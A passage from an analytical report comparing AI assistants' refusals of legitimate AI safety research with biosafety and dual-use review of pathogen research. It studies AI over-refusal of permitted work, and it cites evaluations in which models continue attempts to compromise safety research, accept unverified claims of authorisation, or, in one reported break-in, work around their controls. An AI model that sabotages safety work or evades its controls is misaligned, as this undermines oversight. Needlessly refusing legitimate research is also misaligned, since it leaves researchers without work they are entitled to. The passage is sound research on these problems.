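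The phrase made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but its output was incomplete or otherwise worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasoned before answering, completed the task.

This evidence is weak. All three runs used the same 100 items, so they don't amount to 300 independent tests. The experiment covers one phrase and one task, and all four models are now several generations old. Although the task was harmless, each prompt contained a harmful question, and the phrase may have drawn the models' attention to it.

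A model might plausibly treat the phrase as suspicious because anyone can type it, including people trying to get around a refusal. But to justify refusing, the phrase would have to be far more common among people with dangerous aims than among everyone else. If 1 in 1,000 people had dangerous aims and they used the phrase three times as often as everyone else, only about 3 in 1,000 people using it would have dangerous aims.

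Penalising the phrase could also do lasting damage. Researchers who are refused after honestly describing their purpose will leave the description out next time. Their requests would then look more like everyone else's, and the assistant would have less evidence for telling them apart. The question-and-answer file at AISI is a more hopeful example because Sonnet 4.5 responded to an explanation of the work, though a dishonest user could write such a file too.

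### How Anthropic loosened its biology filter

Classifiers can block far more legitimate work than the models themselves refuse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it deliberately set the biology classifier to block almost everything in the field. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, saw Fable fall back to an older model on about 8% of a broad mix of tasks, mostly science questions. Interconnects quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

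These figures are compatible because most users never ask about biology. The 95% figure is therefore of little use to a biologist, or to an AI safety researcher who routinely has to write about pathogens to test whether models reveal knowledge about weapons.

Anthropic narrowed the classifier two months later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifier learns from written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable should now answer far more often when people ask about their symptoms or lab results, or are studying biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable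 model, Opus 5.

The announcement describes what Anthropic calls a safety margin. Biology requests range from plainly harmless through dual-use to plainly harmful, and the classifier blocks everything beyond a certain point in that range. If that point were exactly where dual-use work begins, small classifier errors or a clever disguise would let some of that work through. Anthropic therefore puts the cut-off earlier, among requests that are very probably harmless. The margin is the stretch between the cut-off and the start of dual-use work, and every request in it is a false positive that the company has accepted in advance.

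Moving the cut-off shrinks such a margin and produces fewer false positives, but makes it easier for dangerous requests to get through. Making the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones can also shrink the margin, without missing more dangerous requests. Anthropic says the August update improved the classifier in this way, and that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

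However, it didn't say what share of dangerous requests the classifier misses, and we can't work that out from the 85% figure. In the earlier example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous, an 85% cut would lower the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged from 2% to 0.3%. If the reviewer still catches 95 of the dangerous requests, the total number of flags falls by 81%. If it now catches only 80, the total falls by 82%. Someone counting fallbacks could hardly tell these outcomes apart, even though the reviewer misses 5 dangerous requests in the first and 20 in the second.

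If the new classifier still catches everything the old one was right to catch, at least 85% of the fallbacks at launch were false positives by Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic had expected many false positives. It argues that the alternative was to keep Fable from everyone for weeks or months longer, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The tradeoff seems fair to a hospital doctor who was sent to a slightly weaker model for two months, but less fair to a virologist who was still waiting in August.

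The rewrite of the biology classifier suggests that a couple of months' work can remove many false positives. The classifier for frontier model development, which Anthropic aimed at a narrower set of requests from the start, may be harder to refine because pretraining code looks much the same whether or not the developer has adequate safeguards. In biology, a question about a blood test reads quite differently from one about making a virus spread.

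### Why a low refusal rate isn't enough

The AISI researcher who wanted some text formatted ran into the basic weakness of judging requests by surface features. Formatting is one of the most harmless computer tasks, but the text mentioned deception. A filter or model that reacts to such words will obstruct people who study deception, because they have to name it, while someone with worse intentions can often avoid the word.

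The assistant that refuses least is not necessarily the best one. AISI's continuation test starts a model partway through an attempt to compromise safety research and measures how often it continues. In the July results, Mythos 5 had the fewest partial refusals but continued the attempt 13.6% of the time. Opus 5 partially refused more research tasks but continued in only 2 of 1,482 samples, or about 0.1%.

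A model apparently doesn't have to refuse legitimate work to be careful. Mythos Preview had nearly as few partial refusals as Mythos 5 in July and carried on only 1.7% of the time. Nobody could have predicted that 1.7% from its rate of partial refusals.

The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports similarly mixed results. Anthropic found that the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Such a model would probably help the university group in request B readily, but it might be just as helpful to someone who only claimed to be a university group.

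A model that helped with every request would have a refusal rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't show that an assistant can judge frontier AI work. Testing that would require pairs of requests that look alike but differ in a fact that matters. In one pair, the first request could be to train a deceptive model and test detectors on it, and the second to train the same model until no detector catches it. Another pair could use the hacking test from request D, on a closed network in one request and an open network in the other. A good assistant would help with the safer request and question or decline the other. AISI varied the purpose of the research and whose training it affected, but it treated all the research as legitimate, so its refusal rates can't show whether a model would have noticed an illegitimate project.

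## What do biosafety and dual-use reviewers ask for?

Reviewers of risky biology first look at the work's topic, as Anthropic's classifier does. But they then require the applicant to describe the safeguards in writing, and they can withhold approval until the description satisfies them.

In a hypothetical proposal, a university laboratory suspects that certain mutations, already found in a few patients, help seasonal influenza survive a common antiviral drug. The laboratory wants to put these mutations into a research strain of the virus and see whether the drug still works. The answer could help doctors choose treatments, but if the laboratory is right, the experiment will produce a drug-resistant virus.

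### The local biosafety committee

In the United States, this proposal goes first to the university's biosafety committee. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires such a committee at any institution where it funds work with genetic material that people have recombined or made in a laboratory. Under the NIH Guidelines, the committee must have at least five members, who together know enough about the technology to judge its safety. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other connection with the institution. Members can't review projects they expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in.

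An influenza research team has to tell the biosafety committee where its genetic material comes from, what it will insert, which organism will receive it, and whether the change will make that organism produce a foreign protein. The team must also propose containment conditions. The committee independently assesses those conditions and reviews the facilities, procedures and staff training. It also needs to know what people will do after a spill or an infection.

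The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) describes four risk groups for organisms and a standard scale of four biosafety levels for containing them in laboratories. Risk Group 1 organisms don't cause disease in healthy adults, while Risk Group 3 organisms cause serious or lethal disease that may be treatable. At Biosafety Level 2, the laboratory restricts access during work, and staff use a safety cabinet or similar equipment for any step that could create splashes or airborne droplets. Biosafety Level 4 is for dangerous agents that have no vaccine or treatment, or whose risk of transmission is unknown.

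The risk group is only a starting point, because the right containment level also depends on the experiment. Seasonal influenza normally belongs at Level 2, but the committee can require stricter conditions if it thinks the mutations could make the virus spread more easily as well as resist the drug. However, committees must get NIH's approval before they lower the level for any project, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules.

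A committee can also ask for a different experiment. It might tell the influenza team to use a weakened strain, or to postpone a planned animal study until the committee has seen results from cells. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this process at US health agencies in *High Risk Research* (2026). Officials told GAO that the agencies' own committees will not approve a proposal until the researcher has dealt with every concern. NIH officials said they wouldn't fund a university project that its local committee had rejected.

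The committee's work continues after approval. Institutions must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. They must immediately report overt exposures at Level 2, and both overt and potential exposures at Levels 3 and 4. Since June 2025, committees have also had to post their meeting minutes on a public website, so outsiders can read some of the reasoning behind a decision.

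The current system spends too much expert time on easy cases. The NIH Guidelines don't let one member approve a project on the committee's behalf. In August 2026, NIH proposed allowing this for several kinds of lower-risk work, including research with well-characterised cell lines. The proposal would still require federal approval for the first request to lower containment for the most dangerous agents. An AI assistant handles far more requests than any committee, so it needs even more to sort them before looking closely.

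### Accidents and misuse

Most of the committee's questions so far concern biosafety, which means preventing accidental exposure or release, such as a technician in the influenza laboratory catching the resistant virus. Biosecurity means preventing theft, unauthorised access and deliberate misuse. It covers information as well as organisms, so it includes preventing a stranger from stealing a sample or using the published results to make a resistant virus elsewhere.

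Good protection against laboratory accidents does little against deliberate misuse of the research, and vice versa. A safety cabinet protects the technician but doesn't stop anyone from misusing the published results. GAO cites experiments from 2001 that produced a strain of mousepox able to defeat vaccines. One article it reviewed raised the concern that terrorists could apply similar techniques to smallpox, which they could do even if no mousepox ever left the laboratory.

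Accidents and theft both occur in frontier AI work. In the hacking test of request D, a closed network protects outsiders from an accident, and good security around the model's weights protects against theft. The comparison with biology is weaker for AI agents that act on their own. A virus escapes because somebody makes a mistake or equipment fails, but the models in the July break-in at Hugging Face worked their way around the controls. A containment plan for such a model has to assume that the model may search for gaps.

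Institutions sometimes use different people for biosafety and dual-use review. UNT Health's *Institutional Review Entity Charter* (2026) assigns dual-use research at the Texas university to a subset of the biosafety committee that excludes its community members. This means fewer people see sensitive details, but local residents have no say over the projects that could harm them most.

### The dual-use test

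For more than a decade, US dual-use policy used two lists. One named 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The other named seven experimental effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. If a project involved something from each list, a dual-use committee called an institutional review entity had to decide whether people could misuse the results to cause serious harm.

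This test would not have covered the influenza proposal, because seasonal influenza was not on the list of agents, even though drug resistance was on the list of effects. Like Anthropic's topic rule, such lists are quick to apply, but they miss danger from anything not on them.

When a project did meet the test, the review entity weighed its risks against its benefits and worked with the researcher on a risk mitigation plan. According to GAO, such a plan can change the design of the experiment, add safety or security measures, or include tests of whether existing vaccines and drugs work against the altered agent. The university group in request B would do something very similar to these tests by trying detectors on its deceptive model.

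Even experts find it difficult to weigh the benefits of research against its risks. GAO reviewed literature on research that could make pathogens more harmful to people and interviewed eight specialists. There was broad agreement in the literature that the work poses risks, and seven of the specialists said the same. The specialists were evenly split on whether it had helped to produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses. One said researchers had used it to test a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, while another said it had no practical benefit. A reviewer who asks only whether the benefits outweigh the risks will therefore get an answer that depends heavily on whom they ask.

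### The P3CO criteria

In 2017, the US health department added another review, called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). It applied to proposed research that could reasonably be expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen with pandemic potential whose transmissibility or virulence had been enhanced. Drug resistance alone would not have brought the influenza proposal within its scope.

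The department's framework set eight conditions for funding:

- Independent experts have judged the research to be scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- No feasible alternative would answer the same question equally well with less risk.
- The researcher and the institution have shown that they can do the work safely and securely, and can respond quickly to accidents, lapses and security breaches.
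- The researchers are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
- The form of funding lets the government and the institution manage the risks throughout the project.
- The research is ethically justifiable.

The condition about alternatives is more precise than a general weighing of risks and benefits because it requires the researcher to compare the plan with a specific alternative. Suppose the influenza team wants to know whether a mutation stops the drug from attaching to a viral protein. The team could test the protein without live virus. But that test won't be enough to show whether the mutated virus still grows well in the presence of the drug.

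The result of the comparison therefore depends on how the researcher frames the question. Someone attached to a dangerous method can define the question so narrowly that only that method can answer it. But sometimes the narrow question is the right one. According to one report GAO examined, experiments of this kind yield some knowledge that no other method can provide, and for two of the four projects sent to P3CO review, the reviewers found no feasible, less risky alternative. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a safer method exists and what the team would fail to learn by using it.

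Request D shows how useful this would be for AI. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a company's network can usually build a copy of such a network with no outside connection. If the evaluator insists on the live internet, the assistant can ask what they couldn't learn from the copy. AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, but it could presumably have supplied those tools in advance.

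The condition that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic is harder to apply to AI. It makes sense in biology because influenza viruses mutate naturally, so studying a dangerous variant early may prepare people for one that would have arisen anyway. AI systems exist only because people build them. A developer can argue that a competitor will soon build the same system, but that prediction depends on other people's choices, which the developer's own work may influence.

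To meet the condition about safe working, an organization needs a record of working safely as well as a promise to do so. A university can point to years of inspections and incident reports, but a start-up like the one in request A may have no such record.

### How health agencies apply the questions

These criteria are of little use if reviewers only tick them off. GAO found that the health department's agencies generally follow the same three steps: they identify the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, judge whether the proposed precautions are adequate, and resolve any remaining concerns before approving or funding the work.

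At NIH, the scientists who review grant proposals for quality also consider whether staff have the right training, the protocols address the hazards, and the facilities are adequate. If they recommend the proposal, NIH staff then use a checklist, for example to see whether the project uses any of the pathogens under special federal control. Committees at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention use checklists too, but they also talk to the researchers. A conversation can bring out things the checklist doesn't cover, and an assistant can have one too.

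Another agency in the department has a narrower purpose, which is to support the development of vaccines and treatments for emergencies. Its reviewers ask whether the experiments are likely to bring a product closer to regulatory approval. It also refuses to fund any research that manipulates pathogens in ways that could give them dangerous new abilities. A funder with a single purpose can adopt such a rule because it can always look for another way to develop the product, but a general-purpose assistant has no such purpose to judge requests by.

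Reviewers often ask for changes to a project instead of rejecting it. When a proposal seems to involve a potential pandemic pathogen, a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute lets the researchers go on to the department's review, remove or alter the part that caused concern, or submit a new proposal. An assistant could similarly help with most of an agent loop like the one in request C while asking the team to add human approval before any change takes effect.

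Officials at the Food and Drug Administration told GAO that they had never denied funding or approval to a pathogen project because of its risks. The published information doesn't show whether this is because reviewers fix problems early, receive few dangerous proposals, or are too lenient. NIH supports roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving agents covered by the old dual-use policies, but the Department of Health and Human Services doesn't regularly publish the results of its risk reviews or the precautions they lead to. GAO recommended that it do so, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

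### The policy of July 2026

On 20 July 2026 the U.S. government replaced the dual-use and P3CO policies with a stricter one. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or by institutions or people of concern abroad.

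Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent's effects more harmful
2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
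4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". One example in the policy is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system.

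These outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the old dual-use policy. The main changes are that the new list applies to any biological agent, and that meeting both conditions now leads to a ban instead of a plan for managing the risk. The influenza team can no longer rely on its virus being absent from a list. It is deliberately testing whether mutations cause drug resistance, the third outcome, so the decision depends on the possible consequences. The team would argue that the mutations already occur in patients and that an escape would change little. A reviewer might reply that the combination of these mutations with this strain is new.

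A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the outcomes and to serious consequences. It can receive federal money only after an outside body has checked that it doesn't fall under the ban. The policy defines "potential" as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

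So the policy has roughly three bands of probability. A project needs no special review if the likelihood of a dangerous result is trivial, needs review if it is non-trivial, and can't have federal funds if it is substantial or the researcher is aiming for that result. The policy gives no numbers for either boundary, so two competent reviewers who both put the chance at 5% could still disagree about which band it falls in. Scientists have raised this problem. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules harder to follow.

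#### From attestation to decision

Before applying for federal money, the lead researcher must decide whether the proposal falls into either category and sign a statement, called an attestation, confirming the answer, even if it is "no". The process therefore starts with researchers classifying their own work, which has obvious weaknesses, but the attestation records who made the judgement.

If the answer may be yes, the researcher and the institution's review entity complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before submitting the proposal. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. The institution attests that the researcher has classified the work correctly, and a designated official certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. Under the new funding terms, recipients must accept that compliance with the policy is material to the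 government's decision to pay them. This wording refers to the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements.

The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that researchers and institutions have missed. If it is considering funding a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. A single independent body reviews these for the whole government, with experts in fields that include microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable, or within 30 in urgent cases. The agency makes the final decision.

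The mitigation plan must describe changes to the experiment that will prevent dangerous gain-of-function research, along with safeguards such as cybersecurity and limits on laboratory access. Under the policy's definition, it is not a plan for carrying out such research safely. If the influenza team's work looked too dangerous, the team would have to change the experiment so that the dangerous virus didn't arise, because promising better physical security wouldn't be enough to win approval.

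This distinction helps in judging AI safety plans. The team in request C could promise to watch its agent loop closely, or it could redesign the loop so that the agents propose changes and a person has to apply them. Watching the loop depends on someone noticing trouble in time, whereas the redesign removes the project's most worrying feature, provided that the person actually reviews the changes before applying them.

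#### Stopping and checking

The policy also includes a stop condition, a result fixed in advance that requires a project to halt. If research may at any point meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours, even if the review body approved the project. If the work only moves into the potential category, or an approved project becomes riskier, the researcher should also stop and report, but without the 24-hour deadline.

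Failing to recognise a dangerous result can bring the same penalties as failing to report one, including the loss of current funding and up to five years without new federal money for life sciences research. This gives researchers a reason to watch for such results. Without live monitoring, which the AISI hacking exercise lacked, a stop condition helps only after a dangerous result has occurred.

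For projects that the outside body has reviewed, the institution re-evaluates the risk mitigation plan at least once a year. In frontier AI work, a plan approved for Fable 5 could be out of date well before its annual review, because Fable 5.2 followed only five months later. For AI, it would make more sense to repeat the review whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

The third-party body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year. This is sensible, because people who answer "no" would otherwise avoid most of the scrutiny. But the policy sets no minimum, and even a 25% audit would miss three out of four false statements in a given year. The funding agency's own check would have to catch the rest.

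#### Computational work

Purely computational research is largely outside the ban unless it involves one of the entities of concern. Such research includes developing biological models and software and using them to design new agents. If no such entity is involved, the policy takes effect when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent based on the computer's results. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy mentions AI's risks but doesn't ban its use in hazardous biology. Instead, the White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments.

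This puts the main checkpoint between the computer and the laboratory, where a design becomes a physical organism. Frontier AI work has no equivalent boundary, because the design, the experiment and the product are all software. The closest substitutes are the points when a team starts a large training run, gives a model access to outside systems or releases it.

### What is in force in December 2026

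The July policy is in force, but much of what it depends on did not yet exist when the government issued it. Agencies had 90 days, until 18 October, to set up the review body. They had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for agency guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to establish their review entities.

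Meanwhile, an older suspension continues. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (28 July 2026) kept all potential dangerous gain-of-function research on hold until the agency had set its own requirements. The government will lift the wider suspension once both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the research as paused in early September. It is unclear whether agencies have since met their deadlines, and until they do, researchers can't get the review that would let this work resume.

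Biosafety committees still work under the NIH Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover disease-causing organisms, even unmodified ones. NIH took comments until 19 October. The new rules would apply six months after NIH publishes the final version, so they couldn't take effect before April 2027.

Most of these rules bind only institutions that take federal funding. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences research has to check its privately funded projects too, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow the July policy. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which legally binds anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens and requires background checks for people with access to them.

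Canada relies less on funding. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act generally requires organisations to have a licence to work with pathogens that cause human disease, whoever pays for the work. Applicants that intend to do research must also have an organisation-wide plan for managing biosafety and biosecurity, so the government learns who is responsible for spotting dangerous projects as well as what a particular project involves. The closest equivalent in AI is a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

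### The reviewers' questions, applied to AI

In the table, "yes" means that a reviewer could put nearly the same question to an AI team.

| What biology reviewers ask | Direct counterpart? | In frontier AI work |
|---|---|---|
| What organism are you starting with, and how dangerous is it? | Yes | Which model, and what have tests of its dangerous capabilities found? |
| What will you change, and what could the change do? | Yes | What will the training, tools or permissions add? |
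| Which standard containment level applies? | No | A team can describe its isolation, but developers share no common scale that matches models to safeguards |
| Does a vaccine or treatment exist? | No | Software patches fix particular flaws, but nobody can recall a model once copies have spread |
| What will you do after an accident? | Yes | Who can stop the run, cut off access and warn outsiders? |
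| Could someone misuse the results or steal the material? | Yes | Who will get the weights, code and methods? |
| Would a safer method answer the same question? | Yes | Would a smaller model, a closed network or a simulated target do? |
| Do the benefits justify the risks? | Yes | The same question, with the same room for disagreement |
| Could nature produce this threat anyway? | No | Competitors might build the same system, but it will not arise by itself |
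| Have independent experts judged the work sound? | No | Most company projects never go through outside scientific review |
| Has this institution shown that it can work safely? | No | An assistant usually can't confirm who the user is, let alone their record |
| Who certifies that the answers are true, and what do they stand to lose? | No | A user can sign a statement, but no official certifies it and no grant depends on it |
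| What result will make you stop? | Yes | Which test score or behaviour ends the run, and who is watching for it? |
| Whom will you tell within 24 hours? | No | A team can name a contact, but a user's plan has no funding agency behind it |

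## How often do those reviewers get it wrong?

Nobody has measured how often biosafety and dual-use reviewers make mistakes, though they clearly make some. Experts have argued for years over projects that reviewers let through. Two government pauses on risky research also stopped work that NIH later allowed to resume or that its staff had judged safe. These cases suggest which mistakes each kind of rule produces.

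### Why there is no error rate

Calculating the reviewers' error rate would require comparing each decision with what the project would have led to. That is impossible for a blocked project, because nobody runs it. The only sign that a project was wrongly blocked is the researcher's disappointment, which isn't enough to identify an error because correct rejections also disappoint researchers.

Ten years without an accident is weak evidence of a committee's good judgement, because even dangerous projects rarely cause visible harm after approval. Suppose a committee has wrongly approved 20 dangerous projects, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a serious accident in any year. It has about a two-in-three chance of going a decade without one, which would give it the same clean record as a committee that had approved nothing dangerous.

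Accidents are also hard to count. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) explains that institutions must report some incidents to NIH or other agencies, depending on the pathogen and the funding source. They keep other incidents to themselves, and no central database collects the reports.

Committees have also kept much of their reasoning private. In 2004 the activist Edward Hammond asked 390 biosafety committees for their meeting minutes, which NIH required them to share on request. Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022) reports that many universities refused, and some didn't seem to have an active committee. Hammond recalled that Utah State University, which he described as a hub of research on biological weapons agents, had no record of its committee ever meeting.

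Hammond's group, the Sunshine Project, also surveyed how 439 committees handled requests for information. It rated fewer than 5% of them adequate on public oversight, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. The group campaigned against the spread of weapons and set its own standard for "adequate". Its rating also doesn't show how well the committees judged experiments, since a secretive committee can still judge them well.

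Other surveys, in 2002, 2007 and 2010, asked hundreds of committees about their reviews. Many of those that replied were breaking NIH's rules by not training their members or by approving some projects without the full committee's input. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to make sure relevant experiments reached the committee. Dangerous work at those institutions could go ahead even if the reviewers made no bad decisions.

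An NIH official quoted in GMWatch's *Breaches in biosafety approvals at major research universities* (2005) wanted to bring committees "up to a common level", and the agency planned site visits. But in late 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for their committees' minutes, and none had supplied any after six weeks. Four eventually did, and a fifth had its minutes ready after nearly five months. An NIH official told Undark that the agency did not audit committees.

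Committees now have to post new minutes online, but anyone who wants minutes from before June 2025 may still have to request them, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes*. NIH has also proposed standard templates for minutes and incident reports, which would make it easier to compare committees.

Minutes show how a committee reached a decision, but a second review would be a better test of whether the decision was right. NIH ordered something like this at Virginia Tech around 2007, when it found that the university's committee wasn't working properly and made the members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Zach Adelman, who later chaired the committee, told Undark that researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping". If NIH ordered second reviews at random and published how many decisions changed, the public would have a rough measure of how often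 committees get it wrong.

### Four P3CO reviews

P3CO review has a complete public tally, but a very short one. The health department's preparedness office lists every case in ASPR's *Research Reviews*.

| Year referred | Project | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019 |
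| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIH released the money in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work |
| 2024 | Not public | Enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of the project |

The reviewers rejected two of the four projects they saw, but four cases are too few to show much about how strict they were. Even if these four were a random sample of possible projects, the true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The rejection rate also doesn't measure how often the reviewers were wrong. Outsiders can't check whether the rejections were justified, because the department doesn't publish proposals it declined to fund.

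NIH's scientific reviewers had judged both approved projects sound in 2013, and NIH had funded them, but a government pause in October 2014 forced the researchers to spend the money on other work. If the P3CO reviewers were right to accept the projects in 2018, the government had held up acceptable research for more than four years. The reviewers also asked for changes that would reduce the risks and increase the benefits, so the delay wasn't a pure loss. But by then one of the projects had less than two years of funding left.

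Four referrals is also a small number compared with the 200 to 300 projects and proposals a year that involve agents covered by the old dual-use policies. Most of those projects would not have made a pathogen more dangerous, so perhaps very few qualified for P3CO review. Funding agencies may also have failed to refer projects that did qualify.

### Projects that never reached P3CO review

Agencies had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised the health department for never giving them a standard for interpreting those words. Officials could therefore apply very different thresholds, as they still can with the undefined probability bands of the July 2026 policy. GAO concluded that the department couldn't be sure agencies were referring every project they should,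 but this doesn't show how many they missed. In March 2025, more than two years later, the department was still working on a standard.

A draft report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, identified similar gaps in January 2023, the same month GAO published its findings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* (2023), the board wanted clearer definitions and a wider range of pathogens covered. It also wanted to remove some exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development, and to have reviewers watch for enhanced pathogens throughout a project.

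An earlier draft dealt with a more specific gap. P3CO review covered pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the board proposed reviewing some pathogens with lower fatality rates too. COVID-19 kills a much smaller share of the people it infects than Ebola does, but it devastated the world because it spread so easily. Reviewers who looked only for very deadly viruses could have missed a similar virus.

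Experts can also agree on what an experiment did but disagree on whether it needed review. In one NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology took spike proteins, which help a virus bind to its host, from eight coronaviruses and inserted them into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. The modified virus could infect human cells. Critics argued that the 2014 pause, and later P3CO review, should have covered this work. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the researchers hadn't made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the project didn't meet the criteria for either the pause or P3CO review.

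A similar argument broke out in October 2022 over a coronavirus study at Boston University. The researchers had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it, while Omicron killed none and the original strain killed all. Critics said the hybrid was far deadlier than Omicron, and the university said it was slightly less deadly than the original strain.

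The university said that both its own committee and the city had approved this study. Boston requires an independent city committee to approve research in the two highest-containment types of laboratory. Federal reviewers did not assess the study in advance. University officials said the federal rules didn't apply because it wasn't federally funded, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

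Whether reviewers made a mistake in Boston therefore depends on the comparison used, and the rules didn't settle which was right. AI reviewers will face the same difficulty, because a retrained model may look dangerous compared with the model it started from but harmless compared with the best one already on the market.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The same advisory board had reviewed a more famous pair of experiments a decade earlier, and it changed its mind about them within months. Two NIH-funded teams wanted to know whether H5N1 bird flu, which by one estimate killed about 60% of the people who caught it, could become able to spread easily between people.

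Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam introduced mutations into an H5N1 virus, then passed it from ferret to ferret until it could spread through the air. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with the virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic. That hybrid also spread between ferrets through the air.

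Both teams had finished their experiments and submitted papers before the board gave its advice. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. On 30 March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing new information, it reversed that advice. The members voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publication of Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

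The board had learned more by the time it reversed its recommendation, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. For example, Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The split vote on that paper is better evidence of error, because all 18 members were judging the same paper at the same time. If there was a right answer, at least six of them, or a third, got it wrong, and more did if the majority was mistaken.

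People still disagree about what the error was. Supporters of the research think the board nearly withheld useful knowledge. They argue that scientists who know which mutations matter can look for them in wild viruses and choose better strains for vaccines. Many critics think the real failure came earlier, when NIH funded the experiments without a special review of their risks. By December 2011 the viruses already existed, and cutting a few pages from a paper would not have made them safer in the laboratory. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, has pushed for tighter rules ever since.

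No known outbreak has come from either virus, but that doesn't show which side was right, just as ten years without an accident don't show that a committee judged the risks well. An assistant asked to help write up a finished AI experiment is in much the same position as the board in 2011. It can affect who learns the method, but the dangerous model may already exist.

### Would another committee have agreed?

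A direct way to test reviewers is to give several committees the same proposal, but there is little evidence of this kind for biosafety committees. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), which draws on conversations with biosafety staff and researchers, describes their work as uneven and highly dependent on each institution's resources and expertise. This unevenness makes disagreement between committees likely but doesn't show how common it is.

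The best substitute comes from research ethics boards, which protect people who take part in studies. When a study runs at many hospitals, each hospital's board may have to review the same plan. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) followed one such study through 43 sites of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The study would only observe routine care, so the risk was low.

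| What the site decided | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| The study needs no ethics review | 1 |
| A faster, simpler review is enough | 10 |
| The full board must review it | 31 |
| The study is too risky to allow | 1 |

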